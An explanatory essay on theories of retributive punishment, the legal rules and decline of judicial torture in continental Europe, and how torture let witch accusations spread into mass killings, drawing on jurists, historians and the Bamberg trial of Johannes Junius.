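# Retributive punishment, judicial torture and doctrines of eternal damnation

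## What is retributive punishment, and how can it be told apart from other cruelty?

Retributive punishment is the deliberate imposition of suffering or other hardship on wrongdoers because they deserve it. The ancient biblical rule of an eye for an eye expresses a version of this idea, Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) defended it, and many philosophers of criminal law support it today. Some religious believers have extended it to hells where God punishes the damned forever. But people have also inflicted terrible pain for reasons that had little to do with desert. Courts in continental Europe once practised judicial torture, the lawful use of pain to obtain a confession or information, and rulers staged painful executions to warn the crowd. A bystander could not easily have told these motives apart by watching, so distinguishing them requires definitions and a few questions to ask of each case.

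### Punishment, desert and proportionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) defines legal punishment as something that a person or body claiming authority imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, and intends as both a burden and a condemnation. This distinguishes punishment from taxes, which are not meant to burden people even though they do, and from parking tickets, which may deter but carry little or no moral censure. The definition uses the word "burden" rather than "pain" because theorists disagree about whether punishers must intend suffering, and because fines and unpaid community work also count as punishment. It also covers the punishment of innocent people whom a court convicts by mistake.

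Desert is a relation between a person, what they deserve, and the ground on which they deserve it. For retributivists, the ground is culpable wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) illustrates culpability with the example of someone who takes another person's computer. She does not deserve punishment if she honestly and reasonably believed it was hers, or if she took it because a villain threatened to break her child's legs.

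What the culpable deserve is more contested. Some retributivists think they deserve to suffer. Others think their lives should go less well, that they should lose their liberty, or that they should feel guilt. Still others think wrongdoers deserve punishment as such, meaning a burden that a suitable authority imposes in response to the wrong. These views differ on whether a painful illness that strikes a murderer by chance gives the murderer any of what they deserve. It might if murderers deserve to suffer, but it does not if they deserve punishment, because no authority imposed it.

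Even if a person deserves something, it does not follow that anyone has the right to deliver it. The legal philosopher David Dolinko imagined a father who leaves nearly everything to his reprobate son and very little to his loving one. The loving son may well deserve half, but nobody has the right to take it from his brother and give it to him. Retributivists therefore need a separate argument for why the state, God or a neighbour may punish.

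Proportionality is the requirement that the severity of a punishment match the gravity of the wrong. Its oldest and crudest measure is the *lex talionis*, Latin for the law of retaliation, which repays a wrong in kind. Kant endorsed it, holding that a thief forfeits the security of his own property and a murderer must die. Most retributivists today reject it as a measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its original purpose was to stop avengers from doing more harm than they had suffered (one eye for an eye, and no more), despite its reputation for savagery.

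How much proportionality restrains punishment depends on how serious the punisher considers the offence. It rules out hanging someone for stealing bread if the court considers the theft a small wrong, but a court that considers heresy the gravest crime can sincerely claim that burning a heretic is proportionate.

### Positive and negative retributivism

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or be punished, and that this is good or right apart from any further benefit. Philosophers call it positive retributivism to distinguish it from negative retributivism, the weaker view that desert only sets an upper limit on punishment. *The Non-Moral Basis for Eliminating Retributivism* (Morris, 2023) defines the positive view as holding that punishment is an intrinsic good, and that any improvement it might bring about later is irrelevant to its justification.

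Kant gave a notorious example of retributive punishment in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He imagined a people living on an island who agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Before they left, "the last murderer remaining in prison would first have to be executed". His reasons were that each person should receive what his deeds deserve, and that "bloodguilt" would otherwise cling to the people as collaborators in a public violation of justice. Because the society is about to dissolve, the execution cannot help to keep order in it.

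The island passage has long embarrassed Kant's admirers, and it is a less pure example of retributivism than its fame suggests. Kant did not rule out that the murderer might kill again wherever he landed, so the execution might protect others. On a literal reading, it also benefits the islanders by sparing them the stain of bloodguilt. Thomason, in *The Symbol of Justice*, examines three other passages in which Kant used the word "bloodguilt" and argues that he did not believe in a literal stain. On her reading, bloodguilt is a symbol for how pressing the demands of justice are, much as Kant used a hand-mill as a symbol for despotism. Some scholars also deny that he was a pure retributivist. The island is best taken as an illustration of the positive view, whatever Kant's own theory was.

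The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a cleaner case and refers the reader to the work of the legal philosopher Michael Moore. A judge must sentence a rapist. Since the crime, illness has left the man physically unable to commit violence, and he has enough money to live on without stealing. The judge could send him to a tropical island of his choice, provided he regularly turns up to be filmed in prison clothes. The public would see the footage, believe he was suffering and take the warning, and no one would find out the truth. Neither incapacitation nor deterrence requires prison here, yet many people still think the island sentence unjust.

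That reaction is good but not conclusive evidence that they want something besides prevention. Some of the discomfort may come from deceiving the public or the victim, which a person could object to without caring whether the rapist suffers. Whether the intuition deserves any trust is a separate question, which depends on how well it would hold up under longer reflection.

Moore thinks it does deserve trust. He holds that an offender's desert is sufficient reason to punish him and gives society a duty to set up institutions that do so. But he concedes that other goods can outweigh the small good of punishing a minor wrong. He also allows the benefits of deterrence to help offset the drawbacks of punishment, though he thinks those benefits play no part in making the punishment just.

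Negative retributivism grew out of a distinction made by the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated the question of why a society should have a system of punishment from the questions of whom to punish and how much. He argued that the purpose of the system is to prevent crime, but that only the guilty should be punished. On Kant's island, a negative retributivist who was satisfied that the murderer posed no further danger would have no reason to kill him.

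Negative retributivism has an awkward implication. If desert sets a ceiling of ten years, the offender seems to deserve up to ten years, and saying that someone deserves something normally means there is some reason to give it to them. Yet negative retributivists deny that there is such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that they should drop the name and call themselves consequentialists (people who judge practices by their results) with a side constraint. Blumenson (2015), in *The Limits of Moral Argument*, still defends a form of negative retributivism because he thinks it best fits both general moral principles and firm convictions about particular cases.

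### The practical purposes of punishment

Consequentialists mostly hope that punishment will reduce crime. It may deter people by frightening them away from offences, incapacitate offenders so that they cannot reoffend, or rehabilitate them so that they no longer want to. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote that "all punishment in itself is evil" and that a society should admit it only where it prevents a greater evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives strict conditions from this view. The benefits of punishment must outweigh its burdens, including those on prisoners' families, and there must be no less burdensome way to get the same result.

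Two recent proposals reject the idea that anyone deserves to suffer. Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso deny that anyone has the kind of free will that desert requires. As Morris describes their model, the state should treat dangerous offenders like carriers of an infectious disease, restricting their freedom only as far as the protection of others requires. Victor Tadros keeps punishment but justifies it by the claim that an attacker owes his victim protection. He argues that if a man has just shot someone and a second gunman appears, the victim may use the first man as a shield. Through further steps (eleven in all, on Blumenson's count), Tadros arrives at a duty to submit to punishment when it protects people by deterring crime. Blumenson replies that the argument depends on whether deterrence works, which is notoriously hard to establish, and that police patrols or job training might protect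 people without making anyone suffer.

Punishment as a way of communicating blame is harder to classify. Antony Duff's theory is retributive in holding that punishment conveys the censure a crime deserves, but he also wants punishment to bring the offender to repentance, reform and reconciliation with the community. The obvious objection is that a court could condemn the crime in words alone. Duff answers that hardship focuses the offender's attention on what he did and serves as a kind of apology. If so, the suffering matters for what it helps the offender to understand, and anyone who punishes on Duff's theory should prefer less of it wherever less would do.

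One consequentialist reason for punishment is that it can satisfy people who want to see wrongdoers suffer, which may keep them from taking revenge themselves. This makes historical punishments harder to interpret, because a ruler might stage a hideous execution for entirely practical reasons that exist only because the crowd wants the suffering for its own sake.

### Instrumental and terminal motives

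A person wants something instrumentally when she wants it as a means to something else, and terminally when she wants it for its own sake. A magistrate who tortures a suspect to get a confession wants the pain instrumentally, and would have no reason to use the rack if the suspect confessed freely. Someone who believes that a murderer's pain is good in itself wants it terminally, and would still have a reason to punish him if the crime rate fell to zero. Their motives predict different behaviour only once the practical purpose is gone or someone finds a gentler way to achieve it.

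A suffering risk (s-risk) is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. People who study these risks look at the history of punishment for evidence of how often humans have wanted suffering for its own sake. Anyone with that desire has no reason to stop when the suffering is no longer useful, and could use greater power to inflict more of it.

This is not a charge against all retributivists. A retributivist can want an offender's suffering for its own sake but only up to a limit. One who takes proportionality seriously wants the offender to get what he deserves and objects to anything beyond that. Some retributivists do not value suffering at all. Leora Dahan Katz, for example, argues that people who carry on with a wrongdoer as before acquiesce in the wrong, and that punishment can be a duty for that reason. She does not rely on the claim that the wrongdoer's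 pain makes the world better.

Older writers had already distinguished excessive punishment from delight in pain. In *Of Clemency*, addressed to the emperor Nero, Seneca called people cruel if they have a reason to punish but no moderation. His example was the tyrant Phalaris, who was said to have tortured only criminals, though with incredible barbarity. He thought that those who torment strangers who have done them no wrong suffer from something else, a ferocity that takes pleasure in savagery. Some twelve centuries later, Thomas Aquinas adopted the distinction in his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent's *Question 159. Cruelty*). For Aquinas, a cruel person considers the victim's fault but punishes it too harshly, whereas a savage person considers only the pleasure of watching someone in torment. The American philosopher Robert Nozick drew a related distinction between revenge, which is personal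 and involves pleasure in the other's suffering, and retribution, which may involve no feeling or pleasure that justice has been done.

These distinctions are clearer in theory than in people's actual motives. A person can feel both satisfaction at justice and pleasure in pain during the same execution, and can make the pleasure seem respectable by saying that the condemned deserves to suffer.

### Three tests

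Motives leave traces, and three questions help to find them:

1. Does the suffering exceed what the stated purpose needs?
2. Does it continue when nobody can be deterred?
3. Do its defenders call it good in itself?

Excess is the weakest of the three signs of retribution, since it can also come from a love of pain, neglect, or an honest mistake about what frightens criminals. Persistence is stronger evidence, because the punishment continues after one of its usual purposes is gone. Even so, officials may carry on out of habit, or to keep up a reputation for finishing what they start, which is itself a kind of deterrence. Nor does stopping a punishment show that it wasn't retributive, since a retributivist like Moore might release a prisoner when the burden of holding him grows too great. Open avowal is the most direct evidence but the easiest to fake, because punishers will give whichever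 reason is respectable, whether deterrence or divine justice. An avowal counts for most when the defenders also act on it to their own disadvantage.

An invented case shows how the tests work together. A port town jails smugglers for six months in a dark, unheated cell, and its council says the aim is to deter others. The next port has the same trade and the same sentence but heats its cells, and it has no more smuggling than the first. The cold therefore adds no deterrence, and the punishment fails the test of excess. Three months into one man's term, the harbour silts up, ships can no longer land, and smuggling ends for good. The council votes to keep him locked up, although there is no longer any smuggling to deter.

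A treasurer, a judge and a gaoler all oppose releasing a smuggler three months early. The treasurer says early release would encourage thieves. Her motive is instrumental, and she would release him tomorrow if she were convinced that no thief was paying attention. The judge is a positive retributivist. She says he owes the three months and it is right for him to serve them, whether or not anyone ever hears of it. She also wants his cell heated, because he was sentenced only to confinement. The gaoler says a smuggler ought to shiver. He is disappointed when the coal arrives, and he would gladly add another year to the sentence.

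If the town had kept only a record of the vote, a historian would know that the punishment continued after the smuggling stopped, but could not tell which of the three had persuaded the council.

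## Why did European courts torture suspects?

Continental courts used judicial torture mainly because their rules of evidence often gave them no other way to convict someone of a serious crime. From the mid-thirteenth century to the mid-eighteenth, a judge with strong but incomplete evidence could lawfully order torture. We can trace this motive because jurists wrote long treatises on when a judge might do this and what he should do with the answers.

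### The shortage of proof

Before 1215, a court that could not establish guilt could order an ordeal. The accused might have to carry a hot iron or go into a pool of water, and the court took the result as God's verdict. That year the Fourth Lateran Council, an assembly of the Western Church under Pope Innocent III, forbade clergy to take part, and the ordeal could not survive without a priest's blessing. According to *Torture and the Law of Proof* (Baker, 2014), England then adopted the jury, while most of the rest of Christendom adopted the inquisition, a procedure in which the judge opened the case himself, gathered the evidence and decided it.

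Judges in these trials followed the Roman-canon law of proof, which university jurists had assembled from ancient Roman law and the law of the Church. For a crime that carried death or maiming, they needed "full proof", which meant either two unimpeachable eyewitnesses to the crime or a confession. Circumstantial evidence was not enough, however strong. Under the ordinary rules, a murderer whom nobody had seen could not be convicted unless he confessed.

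Langbein (1978), in *Torture and Plea Bargaining*, argues that people who had relied on God's judgment would accept human judges only if the rules of proof left those judges no discretion. Fraher (1989), in *Conviction According to Conscience*, doubts that medieval people feared human judgment that much. Some church lawyers had tried to get around the two-witness rule half a century before 1215. Thomas de Piperata, a law professor at Bologna, argued that a judge could convict on circumstantial evidence if it left no doubt, and many Italian cities passed statutes that let magistrates punish without full proof. On Fraher's account, the jurists who defended the strict rule did so because they expected judges to abuse their discretion and saw few other ways to stop them.

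Fraher's evidence shows that courts had alternatives to torture. When a man was obviously guilty but there were no eyewitnesses, they sometimes acquitted him, sometimes relaxed the rules of proof, and sometimes kept the rules and tortured him for a confession.

Judicial torture had legal support before the ban on ordeals. *Judicial Torture in Canon Law and Church Tribunals* (Kelly, 2015) shows that the church lawyer Huguccio, drawing on Roman law around 1190, already thought a judge could lawfully extort a confession, although clergy could not themselves inflict serious injury or shed blood. According to *Interrogational Torture in Criminal Proceedings* (Krey, 2015), northern Italian cities were using torture before Pope Innocent IV authorised it against heretics in 1252, and German cities adopted it towards the end of the century. The ban on ordeals therefore probably made an old Roman technique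 routine rather than prompting its invention.

### One murder under the rules

Suppose someone stabs a moneylender to death in her house. A neighbour sees a carter named Hans running from the door, and the watch finds a bloody dagger and the dead woman's silver under his bed. Nobody saw the stabbing. A modern jury would probably convict Hans, but a court that followed the Roman-canon rules could not have done so on this evidence.

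It could, however, torture him. Torture required a "half proof", meaning one eyewitness or circumstantial evidence of equal weight. In Langbein's version of this example, the dagger and the loot each count as a quarter proof, which together are enough. Most French treatise writers refused to add half proofs together to make a full one, so even if a single eyewitness had also seen Hans strike, the court could not have executed him without a confession.

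The most influential German statute on judicial torture was the *Peinliche Halsgerichtsordnung Kaiser Karls V*, the criminal code that Emperor Charles V issued in 1532, usually called the Carolina. For particular crimes, it listed the signs that would justify torture, such as bloody clothes or weapons in a murder case. It prohibited conviction on circumstantial evidence alone. A judge who tortured someone without sufficient grounds could not use the confession and owed the victim compensation. In France, the ordinance of Villers-Cotterêts (1539) relied on much the same law of proof. Louis XIV's criminal ordinance of 1670 allowed torture before judgment only where there was considerable proof of a capital crime.

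The judge was supposed to ask Hans for a free confession first. If Hans refused, officials took him to the torture chamber, where a clerk wrote down what he said. They might crush his thumbs in screws, or tie his hands behind his back and hoist him by the wrists, a method called the strappado.

During the torture, the judge was not allowed to suggest answers. He was supposed to draw out details that, in the Carolina's words, "no innocent person can know", and then check them. If Hans said he had thrown the moneylender's strongbox into the mill pond, someone had to drag the pond.

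A confession made under torture did not yet count, since the law required confessions to be voluntary. Hans had to repeat it a day or so later, away from the instruments. If he did, the court had its full proof and could sentence him to death. If he took it back, the judge could have him tortured again, and Langbein remarks that suspects soon learned that only a "voluntary" confession would end the pain. The French ordinance of 1670 banned a second session unless new charges came up. But in the sixteenth century the Parlement of Paris, the highest court in northern France, had ruled that in grave cases a suspect could not withdraw such a confession.

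If Hans did not confess under torture, medieval jurists said that he had "purged" the evidence against him, and the court was supposed to release him. French judges disliked this rule, and from the late fifteenth century they began to order torture "with reservation of proofs", a practice that the 1670 ordinance confirmed. The dagger and the silver then still counted as evidence even if he did not confess. The court could not hang him, but it could send him to the galleys.

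French law also had a separate torture for people already condemned. Before judgment, judges used the *question préparatoire* to complete the proof against Hans. After a death sentence, they used the *question préalable* to make him name his accomplices. By then, nothing he said could affect his own case.

All of these safeguards had the same weakness, because pain tests how much a person can bear, not whether he is telling the truth. An innocent Hans who had found the body, panicked and stolen the silver would know many details that "no innocent person can know". A judge might also reveal a detail by accident, and some courts barely verified confessions. Fraher writes that every medieval jurist knew torture could produce confessions from guilty and innocent alike, and complaints about this problem are nearly as old as the law of torture.

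Langbein thinks the courts kept using torture anyway because they had set the standard of proof too high to meet, did not dare to lower it openly, and needed a way around it. He sees the same pattern in the United States, where jury trial became too slow for ordinary use and prosecutors instead offered leniency to defendants who confessed. When he wrote, guilty pleas accounted for as many as 99 percent of felony convictions in some places. The threat of a longer sentence is much milder than torture, but in both systems the law still provided for a demanding trial while most convictions came from confessions that officials had pressed people to make.

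### How often courts used torture, and whom they used it on

The surviving records suggest that torture was much rarer than its reputation suggests, at least in France, and that it usually failed. A late-fourteenth-century register from the Châtelet, a royal court in Paris, lists 95 people whom the court sentenced to torture, according to La Vie des idées' *Facing the Question*. In later French records, Schnapper found much wider use in the sixteenth century than afterwards. In *Sorcellerie et justice criminelle*, a collection of articles drawn from the archives of the Parlement of Paris, Soman contends that French criminal justice in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries was far less severe than commonly assumed, and his studies suggest that torture had already declined considerably by then.

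The best figure on how often torture produced confessions comes from seventeenth-century Brittany. Pinson-Ramin found that the *question préparatoire* at the province's Parlement led to a confession in 8.33 percent of cases. Studies of eighteenth-century practice also found few confessions.

The low confession rate is hard to interpret. Breton judges may have applied torture fairly mildly, or used it mostly on people who had already proved stubborn. The rate doesn't show that eleven out of twelve suspects were innocent, since guilty people had a strong reason to hold out. It is evidence against the idea that suspects in these courts would confess to anything as soon as the pain began, though witch trials, where many courts dropped the usual limits, went very differently. Torture also served the judges poorly, because under the medieval rule each of the eleven failures would have ended with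 the release of someone they had thought probably guilty. That alone would explain why French courts started reserving the evidence.

England had no regular system of judicial torture, since its juries could convict on any evidence that persuaded them, but the Crown sometimes authorised torture by special warrant. In his 1977 book on torture in Europe and England, Langbein counted 81 such warrants between 1540 and 1640.

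Continental courts were more likely to torture poor suspects than wealthy or high-ranking ones. In the northern Italian cities, Krey writes, offenders with money could settle with the victim's family or pay the city treasury, and courts generally did not torture them. German courts mostly tortured the poor and travelling people, while nobles, clergy and doctors of law, including the men who wrote the treatises on torture, had a privilege that exempted them.

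The law of proof alone does not easily explain this. The two-witness rule made it just as hard to convict a rich murderer as a poor one, so if torture had simply been a consequence of that rule, judges would have needed it for merchants too. The rule explains why courts wanted confessions, but their willingness to use torture to get them depended a lot on who the suspect was.

### Did lesser punishments or the Enlightenment end it?

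In the traditional account, judicial torture was abolished because of Enlightenment writers, above all Cesare Beccaria, the Milanese author of *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), and Voltaire. Beccaria first objected that nobody is a criminal until a court has found him guilty, so society has no right to withdraw its protection from him before then. He then argued that torture favours the guilty. An innocent man either confesses and dies for something he didn't do, or holds out and has suffered for nothing. A guilty man who holds out is better off, because he has exchanged a greater punishment for a smaller one. Since the result depends on the suspect's muscles and nerves, Beccaria suggested that a mathematician could calculate how much pain it takes to make a given innocent person confess.

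Langbein calls the traditional account a "fairy tale". Heikki Pihlajamäki's *The Painful Question* (2010) summarises his argument that torture had been declining since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries because courts had found a replacement for it. Courts needed full proof to execute or maim. When states began to sentence people to forced labour, transportation and prison, judges could impose these as an "extraordinary punishment" (*poena extraordinaria*) on whatever evidence convinced them. A judge who was sure of Hans's guilt then had little reason to torture him, because the dagger and the silver were enough to send him to the galleys.

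Two facts support Langbein. French records show torture declining well before Beccaria was born. The Enlightenment writers' arguments were also mostly old, so if they had been enough to end torture, it would have ended much earlier. Montaigne had made several of them in the sixteenth century, and in 1771 the French jurist Daniel Jousse listed opponents of torture in a footnote without naming any writer of his own century.

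But Langbein's word "revolution" is probably too strong for the change in the law of proof. Damaška argues in *Evaluation of Evidence* that the old rules were never as mechanical as they are usually portrayed. A judge never had to convict on the word of two eyewitnesses he did not believe. The rules could stop him from convicting someone he was sure was guilty, but jurists disagreed even about that, and a minority allowed execution when the evidence was incomplete but overwhelming. Damaška agrees that milder penalties gave judges an outlet for what he calls their *furor puniendi*, or urge to punish. But some judges had long had such outlets. Thirteenth-century Italian magistrates could convict without full proof under their city statutes, and they still tortured people. So a way around the rules does not seem to have been enough to end torture.

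Sweden is a useful test of Langbein's theory because it adopted the Roman-canon rules of proof only in the seventeenth century, when courts elsewhere could already impose the lesser "extraordinary" punishments. Sweden adopted both together, and torture never became a regular part of its procedure, as the theory would predict. But Swedish lower courts also consisted largely of laymen, whom the government would hardly have trusted with something so dangerous. In Livonia, a Baltic province under Swedish rule, the courts were run by professional judges, who used torture into the 1680s. Even in Sweden, the law of 1734 forbade tormenting anyone into a confession but let judges try "hard imprisonment" in serious cases, which some historians count as torture.

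Langbein's theory is weakest at explaining why the torture of the condemned was abolished. A court that ordered the *question préalable* already had full proof and had passed a death sentence, so relaxing the rules of proof could not have made this torture unnecessary. Most lawyers found it less troubling than the torture of suspects, and few accepted Beccaria's claim that even a convict has a right to be spared pain. Yet Louis XVI's ministers, who had abolished the torture of suspects in 1780 with little open dissent, tried to abolish the torture of condemned prisoners in 1788. They reserved the right to bring it back if judges reported that they could not do without it. The revolutionary assembly abolished it for good in October 1789.

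Langbein is probably mostly right about why judges stopped torturing suspects, and the reformers probably deserve much of the credit for the legal abolition of torture. Beccaria may have contributed more by reaching a wider audience than through his arguments. His French translator, the abbé Morellet, emphasised the rights of mankind in the text, which brought the subject to readers who weren't lawyers and made it hard for a government that wanted to look civilised to defend the practice.

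### Were the judges only after proof?

Most of the rules on judicial torture make sense only if judges wanted information. A judge who enjoyed a suspect's pain, or thought he deserved it, would have no reason to avoid leading questions or to drag a pond to check a confession. Voltaire suspected that at least some magistrates came to enjoy torturing people. He imagined one whose wife shudders when he first describes his morning in the torture chamber, but later greets him with "My dear, have you tortured anybody to-day?" This is satire, and weak evidence about real judges.

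Confession also had uses beyond proof. Krey points out that courts regarded crime as a sin, so a confession could help save the criminal's soul, and that rulers wanted the accused to acknowledge their authority. Lisa Silverman's *Tortured Subjects* links torture in early modern France to a religious belief that truth lay in the body and that suffering could bring it out. These motives still treat torture as a means to an end, but a judge who held them had a reason to want a confession even when he had all the evidence he needed.

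Krey rejects the view that torture was merely the unavoidable result of bad rules of evidence. Some judges tortured suspects against whom they already had two good witnesses, some tortured people for contempt of court, and some added torture to a sentence as an extra cruelty. The last two uses had nothing to do with proof, and torture added to a sentence is punishment. That courts could turn so easily from seeking proof to punishing suggests that inflicting pain did not trouble them much.

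The lesser sentences are hard to justify as deserved punishment. If Hans killed the moneylender, he deserved death by the standards of the time, and if he didn't, he deserved nothing for the killing. Proportionality can't justify sending him to the galleys because he probably committed the murder. Langbein sees such sentences as the product of a lower standard of proof, not as punishment for mere suspicion, but courts still imposed a lighter penalty for the same crime because the evidence was weaker. The French chancellor d'Aguesseau made this objection in 1729, writing that a court must impose the full penalty if the proof is complete and can impose none if it is not.

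Jurists taught that it was better to let the guilty go unpunished than to punish the innocent, yet they let judges torture suspects who had not been convicted, because they classified torture as a way of gathering evidence and not as punishment. The principle that people should be punished only as much as they deserve therefore did not protect a suspect until the court had sentenced him. Pierre-François Muyart de Vouglans, who defended torture in Beccaria's time, thought that the suffering of a few innocent people counted for nothing beside a million cases in which the guilty could not have been convicted without it. Under the medieval rule, an innocent suspect who endured the strappado, in which he was hoisted by his arms, without confessing would have been released with injured shoulders. Under the Carolina, the judge owed him no compensation if the evidence had been sufficient grounds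 for suspicion.

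## How did torture turn witch accusations into mass killing?

Torture led to mass killing in witch trials because each suspect who confessed also had to name others. The court arrested some of the people named, tortured them, and got more names. Accusations could spread this way because courts believed that witches met in crowds, and many judges thought the usual limits on how long they could torture a suspect did not apply. An ordinary murder inquiry could not spread like this, since those limits applied and a murderer rarely has more than a few accomplices.

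### The sabbath and the exceptional crime

Medieval villagers often believed that a neighbour could sour milk or sicken a child by magic. Church authorities took little interest for centuries, and in 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a canon to prevent prosecutions for witchcraft. A woman accused of cursing a cow was also assumed to have acted alone, so a court that convicted her had no reason to look for accomplices.

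In *Witch Hunts*, the historian Rita Voltmer describes how educated churchmen put together a more frightening idea of the witch in the 1430s, drawing on confessions that inquisitors had extracted from heretics, antisemitic stories of ritual murder, and older beliefs about people who flew at night. They held that a witch made a pact with the Devil, had sex with him, flew to a secret gathering called the sabbath, and did harm by magic. Printed books such as Heinrich Kramer's *Malleus Maleficarum* (1486) spread the idea among lawyers and clergy, and preachers spread it to everyone else. The sabbath made chains of accusations possible, since everyone who attended must have seen the others. Voltmer thinks mass persecution was almost impossible where people only weakly believed in the sabbath.

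Jurists also classed witchcraft as a *crimen exceptum*, an exceptional crime so grave and so well hidden that courts could set aside normal procedure. The French jurist Jean Bodin put poisoning, treason and murder in the same class. *Article II Witchcraft is a crime apart*, a set of rules for judges, states that a judge must try witches in an extraordinary manner because they act at night and in secret. It advises him to imprison anyone accused by even a single accomplice. Dillinger (2019), in *Germany mother of the witches*, notes that Peter Binsfeld, the suffragan (assistant) bishop of Trier, defended such accusations as reliable in a treatise of 1589. Binsfeld claimed that of a hundred witches he had hardly found one who accused somebody falsely.

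In witch trials, suspects largely lost the old chance to clear themselves by enduring torture without confessing. In *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, an extract from his anonymous 1631 book *Cautio Criminalis*, the German Jesuit Friedrich Spee wrote that judges recognised no rule on how long, how severely or how often they could torture suspects in exceptional crimes. If a woman still said nothing, they concluded that she was using a spell of silence and burned her alive as obstinate.

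### The burgomaster of Bamberg

Johannes Junius was a burgomaster of Bamberg, the capital of a small Catholic state in Franconia ruled by its bishop. The minutes of his 1628 trial survive, along with a letter he secretly wrote to his daughter Veronica from prison. Burr translated both in *The Witch Persecution at Bamberg*.

On 28 June the court brought in two people who said they had seen Junius at witches' gatherings. One, the son of the bishop's chancellor, placed him at a feast in the council chamber. Junius denied it. Two days later the executioner put Junius's thumbs and then his legs in screws, and hoisted him by his bound arms. According to the minutes, he felt no pain in the screws, but he wrote in his letter that blood ran from his nails and he could not use his hands for four weeks.

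The executioner led Junius back to his cell and begged him to invent something, because one torture would follow another until he said he was a witch. On 5 July Junius confessed. He said that a woman had seduced him in his orchard, turned into a goat and threatened to break his neck unless he renounced God. He also said that witches had baptised him in the Devil's name and given him a gold coin, and that he had ridden to sabbaths on a black dog.

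Nobody could check Junius's confession the way a judge might check where a murderer had hidden his loot. Junius said his gold coin had later turned into a potsherd, and nothing else in the confession met the Carolina's requirement for details that only a guilty person could know. Spee asked why nobody read through the transcripts of such trials to see whether innocent people could have said the same things.

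The interrogators then asked Junius whom he had seen. He said he had recognised nobody. They asked whether the chancellor had been there, and he said yes. Then they took him through the town in his head, street by street, and he had to name eight people from one long street and another from the next. When he stopped, they sent for the executioner again. They told him he was shielding a man on the marketplace whom he met every day, so he named that man too.

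In the margin of the letter, Junius listed six people who had confessed against him. All of them had told him they did so under compulsion, and they begged his forgiveness before they died. Junius had named at least two of the six, the chancellor and another burgomaster called Neudecker, in his own confession.

He ratified his confession on 6 August and the court had him killed. Burr says he was burned at the stake, while the history blogger Beach (2012) says the executioner first beheaded him, a concession to his rank. Beach adds that the letter turned up in the court's file, so Veronica may never have read it.

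### When a chain grows

Simple arithmetic helps show why some accusations ended with one or two trials and others spread through a town. If each person who confesses names *k* people not named before, the court arrests a share *p* of them, and a share *q* of those arrested confess, then one confession leads, on average, to *k* × *p* × *q* more. If *kpq* is greater than 1, each round of confessions is larger than the last. If it is less than 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *kpq*) confessions, counting the first.

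The values below are illustrative, except that a *q* of 0.08 is roughly the share of suspects who confessed under torture in seventeenth-century Brittany.

| Court | *k* | *p* | *q* | *kpq* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited torture, trusts denunciations | 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | About 75 confessions after six further rounds, and still growing |
| Ordinary torture, trusts denunciations | 5 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | Dies out, 1.2 confessions on average |
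| Ordinary torture, arrests everyone named | 5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | Dies out, 1.7 on average |
| Unlimited torture, discounts denunciations | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Dies out, 1.8 on average |

At the Breton confession rate, a chain of accusations could not sustain itself unless each suspect named more than twelve new people, even if the court arrested everyone named. Large hunts therefore needed torture that almost nobody could withstand; neither a belief in sabbaths nor milder torture was enough.

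A court that used such torture could still have prevented a massacre by being more careful about whom it arrested. If each confession produced five names and nine in ten suspects confessed, the chain of accusations would die out when judges arrested fewer than about 22 percent of the people named, though the suspects they did arrest would fare no better.

Some judges thought it was careful to wait until several witches had named the same person. Spee explained that this gave little protection because innocent people under torture do not know any witches, so they name women who already have a bad reputation or whom others have already denounced. Officials leaked the names, and some interrogators suggested them. A dozen matching denunciations could therefore all come from one rumour.

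The model leaves out the size of the town. As a chain grows, suspects increasingly name people the court already has, as Junius did, and *k* falls. By then, the hunt has usually moved up the social scale, because the poor old women whom people suspected first have run out. In August 1629 the chancellor of the neighbouring prince-bishopric of Würzburg wrote to a friend that four hundred more people, "high and low, of every rank and sex", might be arrested at any hour, according to the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The Witch Hunts at Wurzburg*. A village pastor near Bonn thought that half the city must be implicated, according to his letter in Burr's *The Witch Persecution at Bonn*. Spee concluded that judges would have to stop the trials or eventually burn their own families and themselves.

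### How many died, and where

In *Witch Trials*, the economists Leeson and Russ (2017) report a consensus that European courts tried 100,000 to 110,000 people for witchcraft between about 1400 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Voltmer puts executions at 30,000 to 60,000 but notes that this excludes lynchings, which killed hundreds in the French Ardennes alone. The old figure of nine million deaths is a myth. About 80 percent of the victims were women, although in Iceland more than nine in ten were men.

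The killing was heavily concentrated in some regions. Germany accounts for nearly 25,000 executions on Voltmer's figures, including about 900 in Bamberg and 1,200 in Würzburg. The Pays de Vaud, a Protestant district of Switzerland, killed at least 1,700 people out of a population of just over 50,000. The royal courts of France, with 16 to 20 million subjects, legally executed fewer than 500. England, where witch trials did not normally involve torture, executed at most 500.

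Voltmer thinks political fragmentation explains this pattern better than anything else. The worst hunts happened in small territories whose courts answered to nobody. A minor lord there might hold witch trials partly to prove that he had the right to try capital crimes. The ruler's religion mattered much less. Calvinist authorities in the Palatinate suppressed every attempt at a hunt, while Lutheran Mecklenburg held more than 4,000 trials.

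Leeson and Russ, by contrast, argue that Catholic and Protestant authorities competed for followers by prosecuting witches to show that they could protect people from the Devil, much as political parties campaign hardest in marginal seats. They tested this with records of 43,240 people tried in 21 countries, using 424 battles between rival Christian denominations to measure competition. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 percent more people on trial, or about 3 percent after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Cold weather, which many historians think drove hungry people to look for scapegoats, had no statistically significant effect.

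I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, and some countries don't fit the theory well. Switzerland had only four of the battles but nearly 9,800 of the people tried, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and 369 people tried. The data also have large gaps. They include 90 people tried in Denmark and no deaths, whereas Voltmer's figures imply about a thousand executions there. Battles may also reflect the breakdown of government as much as competition between churches. Leeson and Russ conclude that the strength of the state mattered little, but a country's tax revenue is almost no guide to whether a higher court could restrain the judges of Bamberg.

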